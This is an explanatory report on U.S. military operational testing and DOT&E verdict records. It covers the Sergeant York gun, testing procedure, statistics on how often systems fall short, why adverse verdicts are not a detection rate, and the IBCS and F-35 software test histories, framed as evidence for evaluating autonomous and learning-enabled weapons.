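# Military operational testing records as evidence for evaluating autonomous AI weapons

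## What is operational testing, and who carries it out?

In operational testing, ordinary troops try out a military system in conditions close to combat. U.S. law requires it as part of the purchase of every major weapon. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to show whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results.

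Each military service has an operational test agency that runs the trials and is separate from the programme offices that develop and buy weapons. A civilian-led Pentagon office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the test office for short), oversees these agencies. It approves the test plans of the more important programmes, analyses the results independently, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since 2025, so DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) uses the terms "DoW" and "SecWar".

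Few other countries publish anything comparable. These reports span forty years and are the largest public record of how well independent testers have tested complicated military software. That makes them an obvious place to look for evidence on how to test weapons that pick their own targets or learn from data.

### Developmental and operational tests

The other main kind of test is the developmental test, which the developer or the programme office runs to find faults and to check that a design meets its specification. Suppose the Army is buying a handheld radio that must have a range of ten kilometres over open ground. In the developmental test, engineers mount two radios on masts with fresh batteries and measure a range of eleven kilometres, so the radio passes. In the operational test, an infantry company takes forty of the radios into the hills for a week. It rains, the soldiers wear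 gloves, and an opposing force jams the frequencies. On the third night a platoon loses radio contact because its batteries have run down and the charger is on a truck in another valley, even though every radio still meets its specification.

The Pentagon is now trying to narrow the gap between developmental and operational testing. DOT&E wrote in March 2026 that testers would have to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation of contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that problems turn up while they are still cheap to fix. The argument about cost is sound, but merging tests also carries risks. An earlier Pentagon instruction, which the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) reproduces in *Operational Testing*, allowed programmes to combine testing with training exercises but warned that doing so "inherently increases the risk that a significant problem will not be discovered".

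### The M16, the Sergeant York and the law of 1983

Congress created the test office in September 1983. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces the decision to the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned when soldiers used it in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which did badly in its tests.

That June, Frank Conahan, a director at GAO, the audit agency of Congress, described a wider pattern to the Senate in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (Conahan, 1983). He testified that the Air Force approved production of new avionics for the B-52 bomber in July 1979 and began operational testing eleven months later, with only a few of the simulated enemy radars and jammers it needed. The Navy's own testers recommended against accepting the F/A-18 for service in the attack role, partly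 because of its short range, but the Navy then recommended full production. The Army's testers found that the Sergeant York was susceptible to electronic noise, and the summary that went to Congress omitted this finding.

The services already had independent testers in 1983, and those testers were already finding faults, but Congress had nobody outside the services whose findings would reach it in full. Senator William Roth, who helped write the law, granted at the same hearing that the urge to move fast had benefits, provided there was "an independent check and test of what a weapon system can do" (reprinted in Acquisition Talk, *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested*, 2019). When a House committee tried to abolish the office in 1995, his co-author David Pryor told the Senate that repeal would bring back "students grading their own exams" (Pryor, *Operational Test and Evaluation*, 1995).

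The Sergeant York gun's early troubles helped make the case for the law, but its decisive tests came in 1985, when the new office was in place to judge them. The gun became the office's first major evaluation.

The Sergeant York was a tracked vehicle with twin 40-millimetre guns, a radar, a fire-control computer and a crew of three. The Army wanted 614 of them to protect its forward troops from helicopters and attack aircraft. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) gives a detailed history. To field the gun in six and a half years, the Army planned to do most of the testing after production began. It thought this was safe because the tank chassis, gun and radar were existing, proven designs. Joining them was the hard part, and according to Time, the computer meant to coordinate the system never worked properly. The contract also gave the Army options to buy batches at fixed prices on fixed dates, regardless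 of test results, and officials were reluctant to let a good price lapse. They had ordered 146 guns before Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held up further production in 1984 and demanded realistic trials.

The developmental test ran from December 1984 to May 1985, and the gun met 141 of 163 specifications. Army evaluators regarded seven of the 22 misses as particularly significant. For example, the subsystem that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260. Still, the overall result suggests that the gun needed some more work.

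The operational test, from April to June 1985, produced different results. In 51 valid half-hour trials, aircraft attacked a ground force defended by either the Sergeant York or the older Vulcan gun. The Army had said beforehand that it would count the Sergeant York as effective if losses to air attack were 27 to 36 per cent lower than with the Vulcan. Helicopters hit the force at will from beyond the Sergeant York's range. The gun was ready for action at most 64 per cent of the time, against a requirement of 90 per cent. The Army's test agency estimated 33 per cent when it included time spent waiting for spare parts and paperwork.

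GAO found that evaluators drew four different conclusions from this one test. The Army centre that had run the experiment worried that 51 trials were too few, so it looked mainly at the gun's more than 1,200 separate chances to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency set aside some trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun met the Army's criterion but not its availability requirement. The Army Secretary's office called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan. The test office agreed that it was an improvement, but judged that it did not protect the force adequately and broke down too often to be suitable for combat. The Pentagon objected that the centre's report was never meant to be final and that later evaluators had better data. Even so, the most favourable conclusion came from the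 Army Secretary's office, which was the furthest from the trial and the closest to the programme.

The Army had a better objection about how the tests represented the enemy. Its under secretary, James Ambrose, complained in Stars and Stripes (1985) that testers had let helicopters hover six kilometres away from a gun with a range of four. He argued that Soviet pilots could not hit anything from that distance in the cloud and hills of Europe. Pentagon officials the considered six kilometres a realistic distance for the current threat and overruled him. No trial can settle a dispute of that kind, because it concerns what to test against. Ambrose may have had a point, but his argument has no bearing on the availability figure.

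Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after 64 guns had been delivered. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reported that he did so because the gun offered "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and stopping would save about $3 billion. By then the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion, according to *Time*.

The gun's contract shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. Under an unusually generous warranty, the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, would have had to correct any design defect that kept the gun from meeting its specification, as measured by the developmental test. The warranty did not cover performance in the operational test, so the Army had no claim on the company if the gun met its specification but failed to protect anyone.

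### One programme from plan to production

Statute and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) together set the current procedure. An imaginary Army programme for a vehicle that shoots down small drones can serve as an example. The programme is large enough to count as a major defence acquisition programme.

The test office first puts the vehicle on its oversight list, which covers programmes whose test plans it must approve and whose results it evaluates. A programme can be added because of its cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or the critical capability it provides. The programme manager then assembles a team of testers, users, intelligence officers and specialists in fields such as cyber defence. They write the test and evaluation master plan, which lists every test over the life of the programme, the money and ranges each one needs, and the decision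 each result should inform. The test office approves this plan.

Next, the Army's operational test agency writes a detailed plan for the trial, covering its location, troops, threats, data and known limitations. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the trial may not begin until the Director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. The Director also decides how many vehicles the Army must buy for the trial. These come from low-rate initial production, a small first run that exists partly to supply the operational tests that Title 10 requires.

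In the trial that follows, soldiers who have trained on the vehicle operate it and repair it with the manuals they would have in war. An opposing force sends drones, jams radios and attacks the computer network. The manufacturer's employees take part only in jobs they would also do in combat. The agency can depart from the approved plan only if the test office agrees, and the test is incomplete if required data are missing, unless the office waives the requirement. Simulation can supplement the trial, but an assessment based on simulation alone is not legally an operational test.

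The Army's agency and the test office analyse the data separately. The Director then reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the vehicle is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same report as the Secretary, who may attach comments but may not edit it. The department may not decide on full-rate production until the defence committees have the report. A parallel rule in the U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs* requires realistic survivability testing before the same point.

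The test office can therefore block a trial it considers inadequate, and full-rate production has to wait for its report, but an unfavourable report does not block production. The current law requires only the Director's opinion, although GAO described the original law in 1986 as if it required a favourable finding. The Secretary may still buy a weapon that the Director has found ineffective. The office also cannot keep a weapon from the troops. If the department decides to put a system into operational use early, the Director must report as soon as practicable afterwards. The department can also buy a good deal of hardware through low-rate production without waiting for the report.

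The report's effect depends on its readers. Congress had made further funding for the Sergeant York conditional on Weinberger personally certifying that the gun met its contract, and he was under pressure to cut something. The same verdict might have had less effect in a year with less pressure to make cuts.

The law protects the independence of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for a dismissal. The Director can go directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. POGO nevertheless lists it among the office's oversight duties, perhaps because one published list now covers both developmental and operational tests. The law's protections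 don't guarantee the office its staff, and in May 2025 the Secretary ordered more than half of the staff cut.

### What the verdicts mean

A system is operationally effective if a unit equipped with it can accomplish its mission. Because the judgment is about the unit, a mediocre sensor that works well with the unit's other equipment can pass while a superb one fails because its display confuses its operators. A system is operationally suitable if it is reliable, available, safe, maintainable and usable enough for service. It is survivable if it can withstand the threats it will meet, including cyberattack. The Department of Defense's definition of survivability also covers the crew and whether they can resume the mission after a hit. For weapons, the office also judges lethality.

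A system can receive different verdicts on effectiveness and suitability, but the two are less independent than their definitions suggest. A gun that hits every target when it works but often breaks down is unsuitable. Poor suitability also tends to reduce effectiveness, because a unit cannot carry out its mission while its guns are being repaired.

Test adequacy is the office's judgement of whether a test produced enough realistic data to support any verdict. If the test was inadequate, the system has not failed, but its quality is still unknown. The Sergeant York had a trial of this sort in the summer of 1984. The conditions were so artificial and the numbers so small that the results were inconclusive, and Weinberger had to order another trial.

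The statute also limits the Director's opinion to the items "actually tested". A new software release changes the item, so the earlier opinion does not automatically apply to it. For most programmes the remedy is follow-on testing, which under the instruction should be "more dynamic" for software-heavy and AI-enabled systems.

### Faster routes

The sequence from low-rate to full-rate production is part of the traditional acquisition route, which the Pentagon calls major capability acquisition. Two of the five other routes, those for business systems and for services, have little to do with weapons.

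| Route | Meant for | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Large, long programmes | A full initial operational test before full-rate production |
| Middle tier | Rapid prototyping or rapid fielding | An operational demonstration, light or full depending on what comes next |
| Urgent capability | Needs that a service can meet in under two years | A shorter assessment, with more testing after deployment |
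| Software | Code that reaches users within a year of funding and at least yearly after that | An assessment or a full test, depending on how critical the release is |

The middle tier of acquisition, which Congress set up in its defence act for fiscal year 2016, skips many steps of the traditional process. A middle-tier programme on the oversight list needs DOT&E's approval of its test strategy before it leaves the planning phase. If the weapon will go straight into service, the testers must run the demonstration as if it were a full initial operational test. If the programme will move to another acquisition route, a preliminary evaluation is enough, because a full test is expected later. The risk is that troops will keep using the prototypes in the meantime. DOT&E has also announced an overhaul of its test policies to suit a faster acquisition system, so these details may change.

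The Sergeant York's accelerated schedule may not fully explain its failure. GAO compared it with the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army bought under a very similar strategy and fielded in just over six years. The rocket launcher was a simpler machine, with no radar and no need to engage moving targets. But unlike the Sergeant York's original schedule, its schedule also included time for an operational test of production models before the decision on full-scale production.

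### Autonomous and learning-enabled weapons

Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition is based on what the weapon does, not on how its software works. People often confuse autonomous systems with learning-enabled systems, in which some of the behaviour comes from a model trained on data instead of from rules that engineers wrote.

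The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, is autonomous but not learning-enabled. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming object, classifies it as a threat or not from its speed and course, and fires, all by rules that engineers wrote decades ago. A reconnaissance drone would be learning-enabled but not autonomous if a trained image recogniser marked likely tanks and a soldier chose one and fired a missile at it. A loitering munition that used the same recogniser to choose and attack a tank by itself would be both, whereas the Sergeant York relied heavily on computers but was neither autonomous nor learning-enabled.

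The Department of Defense directs testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to the same manual, but autonomy and learning cause different problems in an operational test. An autonomous weapon fires without an operator's decision, so a mistake that an alert soldier might have caught, in the trial or in combat, goes through. If the weapon's behavior is learned, testers have no written rule showing what it will do at a given speed and course when they choose which cases to try.

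## How often do the public reports find that a system falls short?

Public reports find that a system falls short about half the time. Between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2024, DOT&E reached a verdict on operational effectiveness in 167 evaluation reports. It judged the system fully effective in 89 of them, and the other 78 fell short to some degree. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, seven of 11 fell short. These figures are good evidence that complicated weapons often fall short in realistic trials, but they reveal little about how good the trials are, because nobody knows how many faults the testers overlooked.

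### What the public can read

The test office sums up its year in an annual report to Congress. The fiscal 2025 edition has more than 370 pages, most of them short entries on individual programmes. An entry describes the system and its mission, explains where the programme stands and, as in DOT&E's entry on the F-35 fighter, names the main contractors. It then covers whether the testing was adequate, how well the system performed and how the office recommends fixing any problems. Most entries are two or three pages long, though the F-35 and the Ford-class aircraft carrier get seven each.

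Three pages leave little room for test data, so the detail is in separate evaluation reports, which can be harder to get. The office completed its full report on the F-35's combat testing in February 2024, but the public saw only a redacted version that November, after POGO obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024).

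Some findings are classified, including the office's yearly assessment of the missile defence system. Others are "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which the government still withholds from general release. For fiscal 2021 the office issued two editions of its annual report for the first time, one for the public and one with controlled information for Congress and government personnel. House Oversight Democrats (2022) complained to the defense secretary that the public edition no longer included the F-35's reliability and availability figures, the specifics of its hardware and software faults, or even the basic description of the aircraft that the two previous editions had printed. They quoted a former acting director of the office as saying that the military services, not the test office, decided what counted as controlled. The services, which buy the weapons,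 could therefore influence how much of the office's independent assessment the public saw.

The restricted material may not have been very revealing. Breaking Defense (2022), a trade publication, obtained the F-35 section and found little in it to surprise anyone who followed the programme closely. The office returned to a single public edition the next year after consulting Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). Congress had amended the U.S. Code in 2022 to require a Director who submits a controlled report to submit a version without those restrictions too, but it set no minimum for how much that version must contain. In *F-35 The Part-Time Fighter Jet*, POGO called the unclassified report for fiscal 2023 "rather thin" and presumed that many details were in a classified one. Older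 editions have been harder to find since the office removed the links to them in July 2026, although POGO has archived copies.

### The verdicts in numbers

The office gives full, partial and adverse verdicts. The table combines its totals for fiscal 2016 to 2023 with its figures for 2024, and compares them with the results for 2025. The totals and the 2024 figures both come from DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024. The last two rows also cover live-fire tests, in which testers fire real munitions to see how much damage a system can take or inflict.

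| Question | Fiscal years | Reports with a verdict | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective? | 2016–24 | 167 | 89 (53%) | 51 (31%) | 27 (16%) |
| | 2025 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 4 (36%) | 3 (27%) |
| Suitable? | 2016–24 | 159 | 77 (48%) | 24 (15%) | 58 (36%) |
| | 2025 | 13 | 3 (23%) | 2 (15%) | 8 (62%) |
| Survivable? | 2016–24 | 132 | 40 (30%) | 35 (27%) | 57 (43%) |
| | 2025 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 2 (17%) | 4 (33%) |
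| Test adequate? | 2016–24 | 280 | 185 (66%) | 65 (23%) | 30 (11%) |
| | 2025 | 26 | 16 (62%) | 6 (23%) | 4 (15%) |

The answer depends largely on how one counts systems rated partly effective. From 2016 to 2024, 47 per cent of systems were less than fully effective, but 84 per cent were at least partly effective. A partly effective system might complete only some of its main missions, or complete them only in favourable conditions. One system in fiscal 2023 could complete its missions unopposed but was too vulnerable to complete them against an enemy.

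Systems fail on suitability more often than on effectiveness. More than a third of the systems with a suitability verdict failed outright, compared with about a sixth of those with an effectiveness verdict, so weapons that can do the job in principle are often too unreliable or too hard to maintain. FlightGlobal quotes a typical case from the fiscal 2025 report, in which a new radar-jamming system did as well as the old one or better, but the office still called it unsuitable, mainly because of its poor reliability.

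DOT&E published 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025 but reached only 11 verdicts on effectiveness. In 10 of the reports, it could not reach one or more verdicts because early tests, or tests to support early fielding, had produced too little data. In eight, it had not planned to give one or more verdicts, either because an earlier report had covered them or because they were out of scope. Rushed systems are probably under-represented in the table, because a service that hurries a system into use leaves less time to test it. Of the 29 evaluations in fiscal 2024, six were "early fielding reports", which cover systems that go to the troops before full testing is complete.

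A test rated adequate can still have limitations. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2023 lists 24 of that year's 34 tests as adequate and reports at least one limitation in 26 of the 34. At least 16 of the adequate tests therefore had limitations, even if all ten of the others did too. In 2025, the usual reasons for a lower rating were that little or no operational testing had happened before early fielding, the tested system differed from the fielded one, simulations were poor, or the range could not reproduce realistic conditions.

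### Recurring causes

DOT&E lists the common problems as immature software, poor reliability, unreliable network connections, vulnerability to cyberattack, poor performance in some environments or against some threats, bad human interfaces, and insufficient training and manuals. It repeated this list word for word for fiscal 2024 and gives no counts, so the list shows which problems recur but not which is most frequent or whether any is becoming rarer.

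The notes on individual verdicts are a little more precise. All seven systems that fell short of full suitability in fiscal 2023 had trouble with reliability, availability or maintenance. Cyber vulnerability was the main reason for poor survivability verdicts in each year from 2023 to 2025. Evidence about human interfaces comes largely from surveys, which the office says are often the only way to measure an operator's workload, fatigue and frustration. In a 2022 trial, most soldiers who wore a new Army headset reported symptoms such as dizziness, eyestrain or nausea, which measuring the display's brightness would not have revealed.

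### Did results get worse in 2025?

The share of systems judged effective fell from 53 per cent to 36 per cent, but the later figure is based on only 11 verdicts, so it is weak evidence of a real decline.

Eleven verdicts are too few for a precise estimate of how often systems are effective. Four of the 11 were successes, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 69 per cent for the underlying chance that a system is effective. This is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, and it treats the verdicts as independent draws with the same chance of success. If that chance were at the lower end, four or more successes in 11 would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, four or fewer would be equally rare.

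The earlier average of 53 per cent is well inside the interval. If the underlying rate were still 53 per cent, a year with 11 verdicts would have four or fewer systems judged effective about one time in five, so the decline can't be distinguished from chance. The rate may still have fallen, since the interval is wide enough to include a fall by half.

The suitability result is slightly stronger evidence of a change. The interval for 3 of 13 runs from 5 to 54 per cent, which still includes the earlier 48 per cent, but a result that low would occur only about 6 per cent of the time if the rate had stayed the same. But survivability improved, from 30 to 50 per cent, and comparing three measures raises the chance that at least one will look unusual. Annual figures also vary considerably. Of the systems with a verdict, 65 per cent were found effective in 2023 and 54 per cent in 2024.

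The verdicts also aren't independent random draws. The same aircraft can receive another verdict after a new software release, and nobody picks programmes for testing at random. The intervals account only for chance variation in a small sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

DOT&E also misstated the suitability rate for 2016 to 2022 in its fiscal 2023 summary. It printed 52 per cent, but the count beside that figure, 61 of 131, works out at 47 per cent. A reader who compared the printed percentages across editions would find a small decline that did not happen.

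### Why adverse verdicts are not a detection rate

It is tempting to take all these adverse verdicts as a sign that operational testing catches most of what is wrong with a weapon. That would need a different number, the detection rate, which is the faults that testers caught divided by all the faults present:

detection rate = caught ÷ (caught + missed)

The reports give partial information about the faults that testers found. They cannot include the number of faults the testers missed, because the testers did not know about them.

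Suppose two teams, North and South, each test a new radar and report 20 faults, and both radars get an adverse verdict. North's radar had 25 faults, so the team found 80 per cent of them and missed five. South's radar had 200, so the team found only 10 per cent and left 180 for troops to encounter. The two reports would not show this difference. A better team might find nine of the ten faults in a well-made radar, and its report would look less impressive than either.

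The share of systems that get a poor verdict also doesn't show, by itself, how well testing works. If no sound system gets a poor verdict, that share equals the share of systems that are deficient multiplied by the share of deficient systems that testers recognise. If half of all systems were deficient and testers recognised 94 per cent of them, 47 per cent would fall short of fully effective, as they did from 2016 to 2024. The result would be the same if 94 per cent were deficient and testers recognised half of them, though testing would then be much less reliable. False alarms make the share harder still to interpret, because an unfairly hard test can produce a poor verdict on a sound weapon, as the Army thought had happened with the Sergeant York.

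Accidents or combat later reveal some of the missed faults, which can then be added to the calculation. The result is only an upper limit on the detection rate, and it can be far too high. If ten more faults appear in South's radar during its first years of service, the team seems to have caught 20 of 30, or 67 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Fewer discoveries in service would make the estimate even higher.

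Statisticians can estimate the number of undiscovered faults if two teams test the same system independently. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at around 30. This estimate tends to be too low, because both teams find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones. An ordinary American trial doesn't provide this check, because the service's test agency and the test office write separate evaluations of the same trial. A fault that didn't occur in that trial is missing from both.

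Some faults caught in operational testing were already known, so the number caught overstates how many the testing discovers. In the introduction to an older annual report, DOT&E complained that many programmes "unfortunately choose to progress to operational testing" with serious problems that earlier tests had identified. Reporting such a problem again is useful, since Congress might not otherwise hear of it, but it doesn't show that the operational test was needed to find it.

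Cybersecurity is the area where testers have been most open about how much they could be missing. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2021 covers 56 approved test plans. Of these, 24 dealt only with cybersecurity, and all but two of those identified limitations in the planned cyber testing. The red teams, who play enemy hackers, lacked some of the advanced techniques of a real enemy. They often had too little time to try every way in, and had to leave some routes alone for fear of damaging live networks or endangering people. The tests could not reveal weaknesses to attacks that the red teams didn't try, so the share of systems that really are survivable is probably lower than the 30 per cent that passed between 2016 and 2024.

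### Other limits of the figures

The verdicts cover only programmes on the oversight list. Its criteria favour large and difficult programmes, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a cheap drone bought in small numbers. Programmes that the department cancels early may also leave the list before they receive a verdict.

The list had between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the reasons included completed tests, cancellations, merged entries and the office's own decisions that it no longer needed to oversee a programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's staff, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, said weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". If they are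 right, the share of adverse verdicts could fall even if the weapons do not improve.

The office also did not review test strategies for 52 of the 97 programmes on the faster middle-tier route in fiscal 2024, because the strategies were either unfinished or had not reached it. It reviewed the other 45 and certified 37 as appropriate. When it withheld approval, the usual reason was that the programme had not set aside enough resources for realistic tests.

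The office's standards have also changed. It described its 67 per cent effectiveness rate for fiscal 2021 as covering systems that passed "without any caveats", and for 2023 it counted only final evaluations, not preliminary ones. Under its newer guidance, evaluators should consider physical, cyber and electronic threats together when they judge survivability. Enemy weapons improve too, so an unchanged aircraft that passed in 2016 might fail today. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2022 mentions that programmes sometimes planned to test one version of their software and field another. A verdict on the tested version may be wrong for the version that troops use.

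The lack of an untested comparison group is the hardest limit to get around. Measuring how much good operational testing does would ideally mean choosing at random which major weapons to test, fielding the others untested, and comparing their failures in service. Nobody has done this. Weapons that skip testing in practice are a poor substitute because they tend to be urgent purchases or simpler systems, which differ from the rest in many ways. Testing can also improve weapons before it starts, because a manufacturer that expects a demanding trial has a reason to find and fix faults first. That leaves fewer faults for the testers to report, so fairly clean reports could come from either a strong test regime or a weak one.

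### Four possible outcomes for a fault

Individual faults are easier to learn from than percentages because we can sometimes follow a fault from the trial to the field. The imaginary anti-drone vehicle from the Army's test programme can illustrate the four things that might happen to a fault.

- Caught and fixed: soldiers notice that the tracking software loses its targets when more than six drones attack at once. The manufacturer corrects the software, and a second trial confirms the correction before the vehicle enters service.
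- Caught but fielded anyway: testers report that the generator overheats after two hours. The Army needs the vehicle quickly and sends it to its units with the same generator.
- Missed: the software sometimes mistakes a friendly drone for a hostile one when the sun is low. The trial includes several evenings, but the mistake doesn't happen on any of them, or it happens once and nobody notices.
- Never tested: the turret freezes at minus 30 degrees, and the whole trial takes place in a desert.

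A fault that the Army repairs after fielding still counts as caught but fielded anyway, because troops had to use the vehicle with the fault until the repair. A fault that the trial didn't find counts as missed if the trial included the conditions in which it could appear, and as never tested otherwise. This can be a matter of degree, because a trial with one foggy morning has barely tested the vehicle in fog.

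The annual reports are most informative about faults that testers caught. If the entries are public and detailed enough, readers can often follow a problem from one year to the next and see whether the programme acted on the office's recommendation. The reports are also fairly helpful on what nobody tested, because the office records the limitations of trials and plans. In fiscal 2025, for example, it often approved test plans with conditions, and one common concern was that the plans did not cover enough environments, including arctic and tropical ones. Evidence of faults that testers missed has to come from elsewhere, mostly accident investigations, combat and later audits.

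## Which software failures did operational testing catch?

Operational testers found that an Army air-defence network crashed too often to provide protection for three days, that F-35 software was so unstable they stopped testing it, and that hospital staff could reliably do only about half of their tasks on a records system. In each case the developers already knew about some of the faults, but the testers found more and measured how badly the faults affected users.

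### IBCS, an air-defence network that kept crashing

The Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS) is the software and network that connect the Army's air-defence radars and missile launchers. It combines data from all the radars into a single picture of the sky, which soldiers in a mobile command post use to direct the launchers. Northrop Grumman is the main developer. DOT&E lists the programme as AIAMD.

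IBCS defeated missile threats in two developmental flight tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in 2015. Northrop Grumman's staff operated it in both tests, according to *AIAMD*, the programme's entry in DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2016. The tests showed that the design could work for the length of an intercept when experts operated it, but not whether soldiers could keep it running for days.

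In early February 2016 the software had 32 reports of severe faults against it. The system was aborting every six to eight hours on average, while the entry requirement for the coming trial with soldiers was 31 hours. DOT&E thought the system too immature for a production decision, but the Army went ahead with the trial as an operational test.

This was a limited user test, an early operational test held before the decision to start production. It ran from March to May 2016 at White Sands and at Fort Bliss in Texas. Soldiers operated IBCS for three 72-hour missions, took part in two missile flight tests, and used the real equipment against simulated attacks.

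The Army required the system to have a 90 per cent chance of running for 72 hours without aborting, but in the trial the chance was 6 per cent. The command post averaged at most 16 hours before a failure that made it ineffective, against a minimum requirement of 446 hours. Workstations lagged and froze during missions, and soldiers typically needed about 13 minutes to get one working again. DOT&E considered that long enough to miss several incoming targets and lose whatever the unit was defending. When a relay in the network failed, the soldiers lost the use of the radar or launcher behind it. The soldiers could attempt only basic missions, partly because the software was immature and partly because they had too little training on it.

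A newer version of the software also showed numerous faults in July 2016. The production decision, planned for that November, went on hold in August. By April 2017 Northrop Grumman had completely redone the user interface, one of its managers told Breaking Defense. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* reports that the software in the 2019 developmental tests was more stable than the version from the failed trial.

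Soldiers tested IBCS again from July to September 2020, in a second limited user test that added a cyberattack and a drill in packing up and moving the equipment. DOT&E's *AIAMD* entry for fiscal 2020 reports early results showing that reliability and stability had improved since 2016, but that command posts sometimes showed different pictures of the sky. The simulators that stood in for Patriot radars and launchers also had faults, which made it harder to judge how well IBCS itself worked. The Army made its production decision in November 2020, four years late.

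The initial operational test was due to begin in autumn 2021 but slipped to January 2022 while the programme worked on software faults, according to Defense News' *Northrop says IBCS successful in latest flight tests*. The Army then split the test into two phases, according to *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* in DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report. In the first phase, from January to March, soldiers tracked live aircraft, fought simulated attacks and carried out two missile flight tests. The software had known faults, and the soldiers found more. The system still intercepted three targets in the two flight tests, some of them during electronic attack, Northrop Grumman told Defense News.

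The programme modified the software to address problems from the first phase, and soldiers began the second phase in August with a third flight test still to come. DOT&E planned to judge the system's effectiveness mostly on data from the second phase, which is reasonable because nobody intended to field the earlier version. But this leaves fewer trials to judge by, and the results may slightly overstate the software's performance because it had just been modified to address known problems.

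DOT&E's fiscal 2023 entry called the retest adequate, but its verdicts on the system are in a classified report from March 2023. In April the programme received approval for full-rate production, along with a conditional release of equipment to a single test battalion in the United States. Approval is weak evidence of a good verdict, since the Pentagon may approve production after a bad one. DOT&E also told the Army to complete and demonstrate the corrections listed in the classified report, so at least some faults remained after the retest.

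Problems with the simulation tools delayed a follow-on test until June 2025. DOT&E expected some retesting in early 2026, followed by a classified assessment. The Army wanted the results before deciding whether to send IBCS to units in Europe and the Pacific.

### The F-35's software

The F-35 is a stealth fighter flown by the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Its initial operational test began in 2018. DOT&E's *F-35* entry for fiscal 2023 describes missions flown in groups of two, four and eight aircraft against varying threats, in roles from air combat and close air support to search and rescue. The last trials, in a simulation facility, did not finish until September 2023, and the formal report followed in February 2024.

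By then Lockheed Martin had been building the F-35 for nearly 13 years, and the main verdict was for Block 3F, a software standard the programme had been updating for years. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* notes that a separate annex covered testing of the newer Block 4 software. According to Bloomberg Law, the main report did identify problems that mattered to pilots, including a gun that didn't shoot straight.

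Block 4 has gone badly. Most of the fleet has older onboard computers, called Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2), and newly built aircraft have their replacement, TR-3. The table gives the history of the last three TR-2 software releases, from DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers events through September 2025.

| Release | Versions planned | Versions needed | Planned release date | Actual release date | All planned capabilities? |
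|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not yet released | No |

The operational test of the 30R08 software had three levels. Pilots could fly simple events with unfinished versions to see how a new function behaved, then larger exercises with other aircraft, and finally full missions with the version meant for the fleet. The test team completed four full missions, all in support of ground troops. In February 2024 it issued a "stop test" order, citing two critical deficiencies and poor stability.

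The developers might have found more of these faults if they had had enough aircraft. By that time most of the developmental test fleet had moved to the new TR-3 computers, so operational pilots flew the simple events partly as an extension of development. They continued for most of fiscal 2025 and reported faults to the contractor. That year they wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier releases. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests to check that a change has not broken anything.

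The retest with full missions began in September 2025, during a large exercise called Gray Flag. Pilots had found the latest version more stable, but DOT&E still had too little data to say whether 30R08 was effective.

Developmental testing, rather than operational testing, caught TR-3's worst problems. TR-3 was supposed to run functions TR-2 already had, but the software did not work properly on the new computers. The services refused to take the aircraft, and Lockheed Martin parked them as they came off the production line. In July 2024 the services agreed to accept jets with cut-down software that lacked some combat functions older F-35s already had. They could at least use these jets for training.

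By the end of September 2025 the services had 158 F-35s with TR-3, out of 812 delivered, and none of the 158 was ready for combat. No TR-3 aircraft had completed a dedicated operational test. The programme office had judged the first two TR-3 releases unsuitable for such a test, and DOT&E expected testing to start with the third, 40R03. In its fiscal 2024 entry DOT&E had estimated that testing would start in mid to late fiscal 2026, about two years after deliveries of TR-3 aircraft began.

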